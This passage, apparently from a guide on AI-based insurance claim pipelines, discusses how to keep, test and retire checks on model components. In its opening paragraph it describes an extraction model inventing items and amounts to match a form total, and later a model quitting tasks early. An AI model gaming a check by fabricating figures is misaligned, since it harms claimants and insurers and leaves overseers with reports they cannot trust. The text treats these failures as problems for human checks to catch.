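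Changing a threshold is the wrong response to gaming. Jarmak points out that a higher passing score puts more pressure on a measure that has already stopped tracking quality. If Extract invents items to reach the form's total, reducing the $80 tolerance to $10 only makes it invent amounts that bring the sum closer to that total. The contract's rule that every amount needs a quotation is a better defence.

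Better models can make some checks unnecessary. According to Anthropic's engineer, every component around a model reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and these assumptions go out of date. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it seemed to be running out of context, so the engineer's system restarted it with a written handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer removed the restarts. The engineer first tried to simplify the rest of the system by removing many parts at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. After that, the engineer began removing one component at a time.

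The insurer can safely test the effect of removing a check by letting it run without blocking anything. Suppose the judge of Draft's letters runs this way on 1,000 claims and would have rejected 12 letters. If a person finds that all 12 are good, the judge only causes delays. If four are wrong and no other gate caught them, the insurer should keep the judge.

A check that never rejects anything is harder to assess, because the worker may have become reliable or the check may be broken. The insurer should first run its damaged examples through the check. If the check catches them and an audit of live claims finds no errors of that kind, the insurer can reasonably remove the check if it is slow or expensive. Code that adds up amounts takes almost no computing power, so it is worth keeping even if it catches only one wrong payment a year.

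A new model may also make mistakes that the old one didn't. Each time the insurer changes a model, it should repeat the damage tests, plant faults again, and restore any check it removed based on the old model's error rate.
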